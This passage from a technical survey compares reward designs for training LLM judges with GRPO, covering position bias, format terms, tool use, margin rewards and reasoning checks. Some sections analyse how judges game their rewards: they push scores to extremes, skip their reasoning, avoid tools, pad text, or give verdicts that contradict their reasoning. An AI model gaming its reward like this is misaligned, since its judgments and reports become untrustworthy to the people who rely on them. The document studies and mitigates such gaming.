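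Other judges are consistent less often than random guessing, which would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, answering without written reasoning, was consistent on only 25.2% of MT-Bench pairs. A rate that low requires a strong preference for one position or one letter.

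A more direct test is to give the judge the same prompt twice, since a judge that was guessing would change its verdict about as often when the prompt was repeated as when the order was swapped. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) ran this test on judges of edited images. One of them, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, but only 10.5% when the prompt was repeated.

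J4R's remaining errors seem to be partly random. A majority vote over 30 judgments raised its position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 56.9% to 64.9%. Voting would have helped much less if position had decided the same verdicts every time.

### Adding two advantages

Xu and colleagues call their algorithm Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO, because it treats two prompts that differ only in the order of the answers as the same starting point. For each pair, training goes as follows:

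1. The program writes one prompt for each order and sets the correct letter for each.
2. The judge produces 16 rollouts per prompt, 32 in all.
3. Each rollout earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 for correct format or −0.5 for faulty format.
4. The program computes a joint advantage from all 32 rewards and a within-order advantage from the 16 rewards in the same order, then adds them.
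5. The update changes the probability of each rollout given the prompt that the judge actually saw.

The advantage of a rollout with reward r is therefore

A = (r − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (r − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

Step 5 matters because the correct letter changes with the order. If the judge correctly chose "A" when the better answer came first, reinforcing that output for the swapped prompt would teach it to choose the worse answer.

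Suppose a judge tends to pick the first answer. It is right in 12 of 16 rollouts when the better answer comes first and in 4 of 16 when it comes second, and all its outputs are correctly formatted.

| Position of better answer | Verdict | Rollouts | Joint | Within-order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 12 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| First | Wrong | 4 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Second | Right | 4 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
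| Second | Wrong | 12 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The joint term makes the biggest difference for a judge that always says "first". Within each order, all 16 rewards are equal, so the within-order advantages are zero, as they are under ordinary GRPO. Across the two orders, 16 rewards are 1.5 and 16 are 0.5. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every rollout gets an advantage of +1 when the better answer is first and −1 when it is second.

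These pushes don't cancel completely, even though training encourages "first" 16 times and discourages it 16 times. In a simple model, the judge's tendency to say "first" is b + w·d, where b is its position bias, d is how much better the first answer is than the second, and w is how strongly the judge responds to that difference. Encouraging "first" when d is +1 raises both b and w. Discouraging "first" when d is −1 lowers b by the same amount but raises w again. The changes to b cancel, but those to w add up, so the judge starts to respond to the quality of the answers.

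In this model, each push is proportional to the judge's probability of saying "second". Training can still move the judge if that probability is 10%, but at 0.1% the push is a hundred times weaker. EIS-GRPO is therefore more useful for a judge that is becoming one-sided than for one that is already completely one-sided. Unanimous groups are common well before a judge reaches that extreme. A judge that says "first" 98% of the time gives that answer in all 16 rollouts in 72% of groups.

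Xu and colleagues say that the joint term teaches the judge to treat the two orders as equivalent, but the formula supports only the weaker claim that it adds a signal from batches in which the verdicts within each order are unanimous. It doesn't reward agreement between the orders as J1's both-orders reward does, because a correct verdict earns the same reward whether or not the judge is right in the other order. Subtracting a shared mean also doesn't change the average direction of the update in either order, if we ignore clipping and the division by standard deviations, because a model can't make all its possible outputs more likely at once.

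### The comparison with balanced and duplicated data

To test the algorithm, Xu and colleagues trained several judges from CompassJudger-7B on the same set of about 10,000 pairs. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer to a competition mathematics problem or a logical reading question. Training for the "balanced" judge used each pair in one order, with the correct answer first in half the pairs, and 32 rollouts per prompt. Training for the "duplicated" judges used both orders as separate prompts, with either 16 rollouts per prompt, or 32 rollouts per prompt and twice the training time.

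The table gives the results on JudgeBench. The last two columns follow from the other two if every output had a readable verdict.

| Training | Right in both orders | Consistency | Wrong in both | Average single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.14 | 68.86 | 19.7 | 64.7 |
| Balanced labels | 52.00 | 73.43 | 21.4 | 65.3 |
| Duplicated, 16 rollouts per order | 51.14 | 76.00 | 24.9 | 63.1 |
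| Duplicated, 32 rollouts per order | 51.71 | 77.71 | 26.0 | 62.9 |
| Joint advantage alone | 49.14 | 69.43 | 20.3 | 64.4 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.86 | 81.14 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

The duplicated run with 16 rollouts per order is nearly the same as EIS-GRPO without the joint term. Adding the joint term raised position-consistent accuracy by 5.7 points, or 20 of the 350 pairs, and consistency by 5.1 points.

In both duplicated runs, the judge became more consistent largely by being wrong in both orders more often. Compared with the starting model, the longer run had 31 fewer flipped pairs, with 9 more right in both orders and 22 more wrong in both. EIS-GRPO had 43 fewer flipped pairs, with 27 more right in both orders and 16 more wrong in both. Its ratio of added right pairs to added wrong pairs was also higher than J1's both-orders reward achieved on PPE Correctness, although the models and test sets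 differ.

Most of EIS-GRPO's gain still comes from the judge giving the same verdict in both orders more often. Position-consistent accuracy rose by 7.7 points over the starting model, while average single-order accuracy rose by 1.6. On ReasoningJudgeBench, position-consistent accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, and average single-order accuracy rose from about 53% to 55%. A user who shows the trained judge a pair from that benchmark once, in random order, will therefore get the wrong answer about 45% of the time.

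Each row seems to be a single training run, and EIS-GRPO's lead over balanced labels on JudgeBench is only 17 pairs, so much of it could be luck. But EIS-GRPO also led on ReasoningJudgeBench, which makes a real advantage more likely. The next best judge there, the longer duplicated run, scored 42.0%.

Xu and colleagues trained two more judges on written judgments sampled from Llama-3.1-70B for the same pairs, and both did worse than any of these. Fine-tuning on the correct judgments lowered position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench to 42.9%, and Direct Preference Optimization lowered it to 46.6%. Llama-3.1-70B was a poor teacher for this task, since it scored 38.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench, hardly more than its student.

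### Why the joint advantage fails by itself

The judge trained on the joint advantage alone barely differed from the starting model. J4R explains this in its appendix with an invented example of a judge doing well in one order and badly in the other.

| Order | Reward | Rollouts | Joint | Within-order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.5 | 12 | +1.04 | +0.58 | +1.62 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 4 | +0.28 | −1.73 | −1.45 |
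| Weak | 1.0 | 4 | +0.28 | +1.73 | +2.02 |
| Weak | 0.0 | 12 | −1.23 | −0.58 | −1.81 |

A reward of 1.0 is the worst result in the strong order and the best in the weak one, but the joint advantage is +0.28 in both. The within-order term corrects for this. Without it, training would mildly reinforce the judge's failures in the strong order and reinforce its rare successes in the weak order too weakly.

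The example needs three reward values, though, and J4R's reward can't produce 1.0 or 0.0. Well-formatted outputs earn either 1.5 or 0.5, and with only two values every correct verdict is above the joint mean and every wrong one is below it. The joint advantage then gives less weight to a correct verdict in the weak order, +1 instead of +1.73 in the earlier worked example. That should slow learning, but it doesn't explain why the judge learned almost nothing. Its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 68.58% both before and after training.

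Zheng and colleagues got a different result with PA-GRPO, a method from March 2026 that also pools the two orders but has no within-order term. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on chat comparisons with eight rollouts per order, keeping only pairs on which the model's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. They also tried an agreement reward of +1 when a rollout and its partner in the other order pick the same answer and −1 when they don't. Each cell below gives position-consistent accuracy, then consistency, averaged over three training runs.

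| Training | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.4 / 80.6 | 28.2 / 56.1 | 76.3 / 85.1 | 61.5 / 76.9 |
| Joint advantage | 67.8 / 84.2 | 30.5 / 55.4 | 77.8 / 86.4 | 61.1 / 78.7 |
| Agreement reward | 66.5 / 83.1 | 29.2 / 56.5 | 76.9 / 85.9 | 61.9 / 79.0 |
| Both | 71.7 / 88.0 | 32.4 / 58.3 | 79.8 / 87.2 | 62.3 / 82.7 |

Here the joint advantage helped slightly by itself, raising position-consistent accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. The choice of training pairs may explain the difference from J4R, though nobody has tested this. When a verdict depends on the order, the judge's answers within each order are often unanimous. A joint comparison then supplies a signal that separate groups lack.

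Zheng and colleagues also report that single-order accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 48.2% to 57.1% with both changes. The 57.1% can't be right if their other two figures are, because a judge that is right in both orders on 32.4% of pairs and consistent on 58.3% can average at most 53.3% accuracy across the two orders.

As a side effect of the agreement reward, a judge that can't find the better answer earns more by being wrong in both orders than by being right in only one. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. With the agreement reward included, two correct verdicts total 4, two wrong ones total 0, and one of each totals −2.

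The usual swap of two answers changes both the position and the letter of each. Zheng and colleagues also tested their finished judge by changing only one of these. On PreferenceBench, it was consistent on 87.2% of pairs under the usual swap, 66.9% when the answers changed position but kept their letters, and 62.8% when only the letters changed. It had apparently learned to handle the swap used in training better than it had learned to ignore position. J4R trained on the same kind of swap and may have the same weakness, but Xu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

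Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, studied the same problem outside judging, with questions whose supporting documents or worked examples can appear in any order. They describe their method as the first use of reinforcement learning against order sensitivity, although J4R's preprint is a year older. For each question, the model writes one output in each of eight orders. One term compares an output's reward r with the average m over the eight orders, and the other compares m with the average b over the whole batch. The experiments weighted them equally, which gives

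½(r − m) + ½(m − b) = ½(r − b)

The average over the eight orders cancels out, so the tested method only compares each output with the whole batch. It made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 0.1 to 3.5 points more consistent than a fine-tuned version on all five tasks. Using only the first term, which compares outputs across orders, made the model slightly less consistent on four of the five. These results agree with Xu and colleagues' finding that a joint comparison isn't enough, but also suggest that a method can improve consistency without comparing the orders.

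### Group size, chat and the missing comparison

EIS-GRPO's advantage depends on having enough rollouts. Xu and colleagues varied the total number per pair and tested the judges on ReasoningJudgeBench.

| Rollouts per pair | Right in both orders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40.93 | 74.92 |
| 24 | 40.66 | 72.49 |
| 32 | 45.04 | 80.51 |
| 64 | 44.71 | 79.97 |

With 16 or 24 rollouts, the method did no better than ordinary GRPO with balanced labels and 32 rollouts, which scored 41.3% with a consistency of 75.5%. The jump between 24 and 32 is odd, because going from 12 to 16 rollouts per order changes the advantages very little. Variation between runs may explain part of it, though the similar result with 64 suggests that the improvement isn't just chance. Larger groups lengthen training but don't need more memory, since the program processes the updates in sequence.

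Training on mathematics and logic also made the main judge worse at assessing conversation. The table gives scores on the three benchmarks from the original comparison. It includes a second version of J4R, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model.

| Judge | Helpfulness and safety | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B | 83.3 | 70.0 | 64.2 |
| J4R from CompassJudger | 77.8 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
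| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| J4R from Qwen | 76.5 | 62.7 | 60.8 |

The Qwen model improved on everything, while CompassJudger was already a specialised judge and had more existing skill to lose. The narrow training data are the most likely cause of the losses. But Xu and colleagues used only one training set and don't report these scores for the balanced or duplicated judges, so the algorithm could also have contributed.

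J4R also doesn't compare EIS-GRPO with the both-orders reward in J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues, although J4R's ACL version cites that paper. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it could be useful to combine them by computing EIS-GRPO's two advantages from the sum of the correctness and both-orders rewards. Training judges from the same model with each method and with the combination would show whether J4R's gain comes from the joint comparison or whether J1's simpler change to the reward achieves as much.

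Salesforce trained its next judges differently. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes models with 8 and 20 billion parameters trained on 2.5 million examples. Salesforce repeatedly sampled judgments and fine-tuned the models on the correct ones, much as in Self-Taught Evaluators. The 8-billion-parameter judge rivals larger judges trained with reinforcement learning.

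## Format conditions, tool use and finer scores, May 2025 to early 2026

The reward functions for JudgeLRM, J4R and RM-R1's cold-start judges all added a format term to the reward for a correct verdict. Other developers gave the reward only if the format was correct, and some scored verdicts on a finer scale than right or wrong.

### Adding a format term or setting a condition

MR. Judge, from May 2025, adds the two terms. It is a judge with 3 or 7 billion parameters that reads a question about an image and picks the best of two to four answers. Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, gave each rollout

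R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy and format are each 1 or 0. A wrong verdict in the right format therefore earns 0.1. A correct verdict with a faulty tag earns 0.9, as long as the program can still read it.

TIR-Judge, from October 2025, multiplies instead. It can write and run Python code while it judges, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, defined its reward as

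R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × F × T)

where C is 1 for a correct verdict, F is 1 for correct format, T is 1 for clean tool use, and each is otherwise 0. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however tidy it is.

The table compares both rewards with a strict condition, under which the reward is 1 only if the verdict and format are both correct. The group has eight rollouts, none with tool-use errors. Each cell shows the reward followed by the GRPO advantage.

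| Output | Rollouts | MR. Judge | TIR-Judge | Strict condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right format | 4 | 1.0 / +0.82 | 1.0 / +1.00 | 1 / +1 |
| Right verdict, faulty format | 1 | 0.9 / +0.59 | 0.1 / −0.84 | 0 / −1 |
| Wrong verdict, right format | 2 | 0.1 / −1.21 | 0 / −1.05 | 0 / −1 |
| Wrong verdict, faulty format | 1 | 0 / −1.44 | 0 / −1.05 | 0 / −1 |

The rewards differ most in the second row, where the verdict is correct but the format is faulty. MR. Judge's sum reinforces such a response, while either condition makes it less likely.

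Adding a format reward to the correctness reward can also reinforce wrong verdicts. MR. Judge samples five rollouts per question. If all five verdicts are wrong and one has a formatting error, the four well-formatted ones each get a reward of 0.1 and the other gets 0. GRPO then assigns an advantage of +0.5 to each of the four and −2 to the other. Under a plain correctness reward, four correct verdicts and one wrong one would get the same advantages. If correct formatting were a condition for the correctness reward instead of earning its own, all five rewards would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the question.

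Early in training, a judge may not produce a single clean output in a group. Under a strict condition, every reward in that group is zero, even if some verdicts are right. TIR-Judge avoids this by giving correct verdicts 0.1 and wrong ones 0 when no output is clean. GRPO turns these rewards into the same advantages as 1 and 0.

### MR. Judge's runaway reasoning

MR. Judge's accuracy on validation questions rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but its format score stalled and then fell. Pi and colleagues found that most outputs with a format score of zero contained either repeated text or endless reasoning. They attribute this to a reward that often favoured longer outputs, in a model that had seen little long text in its original training.

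Their solution was to give a reward of 0 to any output longer than 1,024 tokens and to reward all other outputs with the same weighted sum as before. Both the accuracy and format scores then rose.

The cap probably worked by penalising long outputs that did finish. Outputs that never reached a verdict already earned 0 under the sum, so the cap didn't affect them. But a correct, well-formatted output of 1,500 tokens earned 1 before the cap and 0 after it, which stopped the judge from drifting towards lengths it couldn't handle. A larger weight on format would not have done this, because those outputs had no formatting errors.

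A judge could also earn MR. Judge's reward through a shortcut in the training data. Pi and colleagues treated an existing answer about each image as the best one and had a model insert errors into copies of it, so a judge might learn to recognise edited text. The 7-billion-parameter judge's score on VL-RewardBench, a separate benchmark of questions about images, suggests that it learned more than that, rising from 70.3% after fine-tuning on example judgments to 75.5% after reinforcement learning. Pi and colleagues also shuffled the answers and their letters, a step they call essential for an unbiased judge. As in earlier designs, shuffling balances the labels but does not compare the judge's verdicts on the same answers in different orders.

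### TIR-Judge and the reward for tool use

One of TIR-Judge's published examples shows why a judge might need code. The task is to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that found 58 Os in the first answer and 60 in the second. The program also found lowercase text in the second, so TIR-Judge correctly chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B model counted without code and found 23 and 20, yet it chose the second answer partly because that answer supposedly had more.

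The correctness term C covers three kinds of judging:

- Pointwise: 1 if the better answer gets a strictly higher score than the worse one.
- Pairwise: 1 if the judge names the better answer.
- Listwise: 1 if the judge names the best of three or more answers.

Most of the 26,000 training examples are pointwise or pairwise, in equal numbers, and about 1,500 are listwise. A pointwise tie earns 0 in training but half credit in testing.

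The tool term T is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. The format term F covers the tags, and on safety and general helpfulness questions it is 1 only if the judge runs no code. A correct verdict on a safety question therefore earns 0.1 if the judge ran a program first, even if the program ran without errors.

This reward doesn't require the judge to use its tools. A judge that writes no code can't trigger a code failure, so it appears to earn the full 1 if it guesses the right answer to the letter question without counting. A judge whose first program crashes earns only 0.1, even if it then fixes the program and reaches the right verdict. The safest way to earn the tool term is therefore to write trivial code or none. In Deng and colleagues' trial with a verdict-only reward, the judge did stop running tests.

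TIR-Judge doesn't seem to have done that. The table gives pairwise judging accuracy on PPE Correctness and on its instruction-following part, where code is especially useful.

| Judge | Instruction following | Average of all five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without tools | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools, no judge training | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 80.8 | 75.7 |

Access to tools barely helped until the model had trained with them. Xu, Chen and colleagues also trained judges on the same data without code execution. Those judges did worse on reasoning and instruction following but slightly better on chat and safety, so the tools account for some of the gain. Syntax errors fell from 4.95% before training to 1.20% after. The developers attribute this to better programming, although simpler programs would also produce fewer errors.

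The published ablations vary the tools, the mix of training data and the number of training rounds, but not the reward terms, so we don't know how much the format and tool conditions contribute. Their influence may be small, because training skips any question on which all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong. For example, if all eight verdicts were correct but three came with crashed code, the judge would learn nothing from them about avoiding crashes.

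TIR-Judge-Zero's training schedule also encourages clean outputs. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model samples four judgments per question. The developers take those that earn the full reward, pick the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls, and fine-tune the original model on the selected judgments before the next round. Although TIR-Judge-Zero learned from no other model's judgments, it scored 75.7% on PPE Correctness, compared with 73.0% for a version whose training started with Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments. The 8-billion-parameter judge also scored 73.4% on the listwise benchmark RewardBench 2, close to the 76.5% of Claude Opus 4, which led the leaderboard at the time.

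These pairwise tests show each pair in a single random order, so they don't measure position bias. The reported comparison also overstates TIR-Judge's lead over J1. TIR-Judge's developers list 72.0% on JudgeBench for their 8-billion-parameter judge and 42.0% for the J1 judge of the same size, but the J1 figure counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders. J1 scored about 57% when averaged over single orders.

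### Think-J: offline and online training

Huang, He and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Think-J, a pairwise judge from Alibaba, on 707 judgments by DeepSeek-R1 and then tried two kinds of further training.

The offline method has no numerical reward. The judge assesses a pair, and a second model, the critic, writes a judgment for the opposite verdict. The judge then trains on both texts with Direct Preference Optimization, plus ordinary fine-tuning on the correct one. The critic knows which verdict it must defend, so its arguments carry the same risk as DeepSeek-GRM's hinted judgments. If the judge is right on 80% of pairs, the critic's text is rejected 80% of the time, so the judge could also improve its training score by sounding less like the critic, without judging better. Because the two models learned from the same 707 examples, their styles may be too similar for this to matter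 much.

The online method is GRPO with a weighted sum of three terms:

R = α × accuracy + β × format + γ × strength

The accuracy term is 1 or 0, and the format term is 0 if the format is correct and −0.5 if it is faulty. For the strength term, the judge rates how much better its chosen answer is, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much), and the program compares this rating with an annotated strength.

The table gives scores on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human preferences.

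| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 707 judgments | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Offline | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Online | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Online training did better with both models, though the 0.9-point lead with Llama could easily be due to chance. Long reasoning was a problem here, as it was for MR. Judge. The 707 examples contain only R1's closing explanations. When Huang and colleagues used R1's full reasoning instead, online training brought Llama to only 78.7.

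The conference version of *Think-J* (2026) tests different weights for the format and strength terms, with α fixed at 1.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Format weight 1 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| Format weight 0.5 | 90.3 | 84.3 |
| Format weight 0 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Strength weight 0 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| Strength weight 0.2 | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| Strength weight 0.5 | 74.8 | 78.3 |

Removing the format penalty lowered the larger judge's score by 11 points, to below the untrained model's 86.5. This is hard to reconcile with RM-R1 and J1, where a format reward made no clear difference. One explanation is that Think-J's format check looks for the tags around the written reasoning, so without the penalty a judge can skip the reasoning and still earn full credit for its verdict. The larger judge's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 92.0 to 67.3, which is consistent with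 this explanation. Counting the judgments without reasoning would test it.

### Preference strength and score margins

As printed, the strength formula adds the distance between the stated and annotated strength, which would reward the judge for larger errors. The training program probably subtracted the distance, in which case well-formatted outputs received the following rewards.

| Verdict | Error in strength | Reward, weight 0.2 | Reward, weight 0.5 |
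|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Right | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

With a weight of 0.5, a correct verdict with the wrong strength can earn no more than a wrong verdict with the right strength. That may be why both judges did so badly at this setting. A judge can also keep its strength error to at most one step by always answering 2. Even at the better weight of 0.2, the strength term raised the larger judge's score by only a point and lowered the smaller one's by 0.8.

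Huang and colleagues chose a three-step scale because an earlier design had failed. In that design, based on JudgeLRM's, the judge scored both answers and the reward depended on the gap between the scores. Again the signs look reversed in print, but the intention was evidently to add the gap for a correct verdict and subtract it for a wrong one. If the judge is right with probability p and reports a gap of m, its expected reward is

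p·m − (1 − p)·m = (2p − 1)·m

This grows with m whenever p is above one half, so even a judge that is only slightly more accurate than chance maximizes its expected reward by reporting the widest gap the scale allows.

With a margin reward that grew with the gap between scores, the judges drove their scores to extremes such as 0 and 100. Accuracy also fell, with the Qwen 7B judge scoring 82.0 on RewardBench instead of 85.3. Huang and colleagues tried several other versions of the margin reward, and none fixed the problem. This is much stronger evidence of gaming than JudgeLRM's results, though JudgeLRM's bonus for a wide margin is small and does not grow with the gap.

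A squared-error rule penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the judge outputs a probability q that its verdict is right, and receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. A judge that is right 80% of the time averages a reward of 0.84 if it outputs q = 0.8, but only 0.80 if it outputs q = 1.

### Distance from human scores

NVIDIA's judges learn from people's scores as well as their preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the judge rates each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and then ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Its reward is

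R = −C₁ × (format fault) − |P₁ − G₁| − |P₂ − G₂| − C₂ × |Pᵣ − Gᵣ|

where each P is the judge's number and each G is the human one. C₂ is 1, and C₁, the penalty for faulty format, is 100. A perfect judgment earns 0.

Unlike the other rewards in this section, this one has no separate term for choosing the right answer. For example, people might rate two answers 4 and 3 and give the pair a ranking of 3, which means the first answer is slightly better.

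| Judge's scores | Judge's ranking | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 3 | Right | 0 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | Right, by ranking only | −1 |
| 3, 4 | 4 | Wrong | −3 |
| 5, 2 | 1 | Right | −4 |

The exaggerated judgment in the last row earns less than the one that picks the wrong answer. JudgeLRM's reward does the opposite, penalizing a wrong choice more than an exaggerated judgment. On a clear pair, with human scores of 5 and 1 and a ranking of 1, a complete reversal lowers the reward by 13 points. The reward therefore penalizes obvious mistakes most, which is sensible if human labels are least reliable on close pairs.

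This design removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a judge might instead stay near the middle of the scale. Suppose half the pairs have a ranking of 2 and half have 5. A judge that always answers 3 is off by 1.5 on average, and so is one that guesses randomly between 2 and 5. Once a judge can pick the correct ranking more than half the time, answering 2 or 5 gives a smaller average error than always answering 3. This does not hold when most labels are near the middle, as in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference.

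The judge's answer still doesn't show how confident it is. To minimise the expected absolute distance, the judge should report the median of its probability distribution over labels, so it should answer 2 whether it gives that label a 60% or a 95% chance. With squared distance it should report the mean, which is 3.2 in the first case and 2.15 in the second if the remaining probability is on 5.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used the same reward to train a much larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, but cut the format penalty from 100 to 10. The cut makes sense under GRPO, because a very large penalty hides the differences between the other rollouts. Suppose eight judgments miss the human numbers by totals of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and one of the two that miss by 2 has a formatting fault.

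| Judgment | Advantage with no penalty | With a penalty of 10 | With a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (off by 0) | +1.32 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| Worst (off by 6) | −2.02 | −0.65 | +0.27 |
| Faulty format (off by 2) | +0.21 | −2.30 | −2.64 |

With the larger penalty, a single formatting fault in a group causes training to reinforce even the group's worst judgment, about 60% as strongly as the best.

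The larger judge improved steadily on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test during training, which would be unlikely if it had started giving only scores near the middle of the scale. It trained on every pair in both orders, but this reward doesn't compare its outputs for the two orders.

The results don't show that score distances work better than a plain correctness reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares its judge with conventional reward models, which output a score without reasoning. Trained on all the data, the judge scored 75.1% on JudgeBench and the conventional model 68.9%, but the judge took about a hundred times as much compute to train and started from a different model. When the judge started from Llama-3.3-70B, as the conventional model did, it reached only 53.4%. The starting model's reasoning ability evidently mattered far more than the reward.

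*RewardAnything* (2025) combines even more terms. Its accuracy reward includes partial credit for scores close to the true ones, and credit for matching their overall distribution, such as the mean and variance. A bad judgment can easily earn the distribution credit. If three answers deserve 5, 3 and 1, a judge that gives them 1, 3 and 5 matches the mean and variance exactly. The format reward includes a bonus for substantial reasoning text, which padding could satisfy, and another for scores that agree with the judge's own ranking, which a consistently wrong judge would also earn.

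### Ties

NVIDIA's ranking scale has no middle value, so the judge must prefer one answer even when it gives both the same helpfulness score. The guidelines for human annotators told them to slightly prefer the shorter answer when two seemed tied. A judge could therefore match some of the annotators' labels by comparing lengths.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses the ranking to separate equal scores. If both answers get a score s and the ranking is r, the first answer's score becomes s + (3.5 − r) and the second's becomes s + (r − 3.5). Two answers rated 4 with a ranking of 3 end up at 4.5 and 3.5. With a ranking of 1, they end up at 6.5 and 1.5, which is a wider gap than between untied scores of 5 and 1. A judge that has learned the human guidelines should rarely give tied answers a ranking of 1, because the guidelines reserve "much better" for answers at least two points apart.

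## Rewards for the written reasoning and rewards without human labels, 2025 to 2026

Almost every reward described so far depends on the judge's verdict or scores, with extra terms for format, length or tool use. A judge can earn the full reward with reasoning that is wrong or even favours the answer it rejects. From May 2025, some developers began to reward the reasoning as well. Others dropped preference labels and rewarded judges for agreement among their own outputs.

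### Reasoning that contradicts the verdict

R1-Reward is a 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge of answers about images. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, report that during training the judge would often conclude in its reasoning that the second answer was better and then name the first. If the first answer really is better, a correctness reward reinforces the contradiction. They therefore had another 7-billion-parameter model check whether the reasoning and the verdict agreed, and used the reward

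R = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

where each term is 1 or 0. Suppose the first answer is better and the format is right. The last column shows what would happen if the program simply added the consistency term.

| Reasoning favours | Verdict | Reward | Reward with consistency added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | First | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | Second | 0.5 | 1.0 |
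| First | Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying removes the credit for a wrong verdict that matches the reasoning. But a judge whose reasoning favors the worse answer still earns a full point more by contradicting that reasoning than by following it. The check also ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a paragraph that praises the better answer for its bullet points passes.

R1-Reward scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, but we can't tell how much the consistency term contributed, because Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the model trained without it. They report only that removing it caused "significant hallucination behaviors" and unstable evaluations. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the same kind of consistency check to evaluate judges, and runs it with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

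### How often correct verdicts have poor reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict by consistent but shallow reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared two answers to a request for ads. The ads were for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred answer B, mainly because A never named the product and broke the limit. Both models also chose B, but o3 spotted both faults in A, while o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters".

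*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 pairs. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. On mathematics problems, where lucky guesses seldom succeed, correct answers rarely came with faulty working.

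In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that larger judges, too, often reach correct verdicts with reasons that fail their check. The last three columns give the share of correct verdicts for which this happened.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Failed on HelpSteer3 | Failed on RewardBench 2 | Failed on PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
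| RM-R1, 32B, from DeepSeek's distilled model | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from ordinary Qwen | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B before judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, correctness reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

The absolute rates are probably too high, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its own failure rate was between 1.6% and 5.6%, well below that of any other model, so some of the failures recorded for other judges are likely only differences from Gemini. On two of the three benchmarks, Gemini also had the preference label when it wrote the reference, which carries the same risk as DeepSeek-GRM's hinted judgments.

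Comparisons between versions of one model are more reliable. The correctness reward slightly raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy but made its reasons worse on all three benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the failure rates changed by only one or two points and did not always rise.

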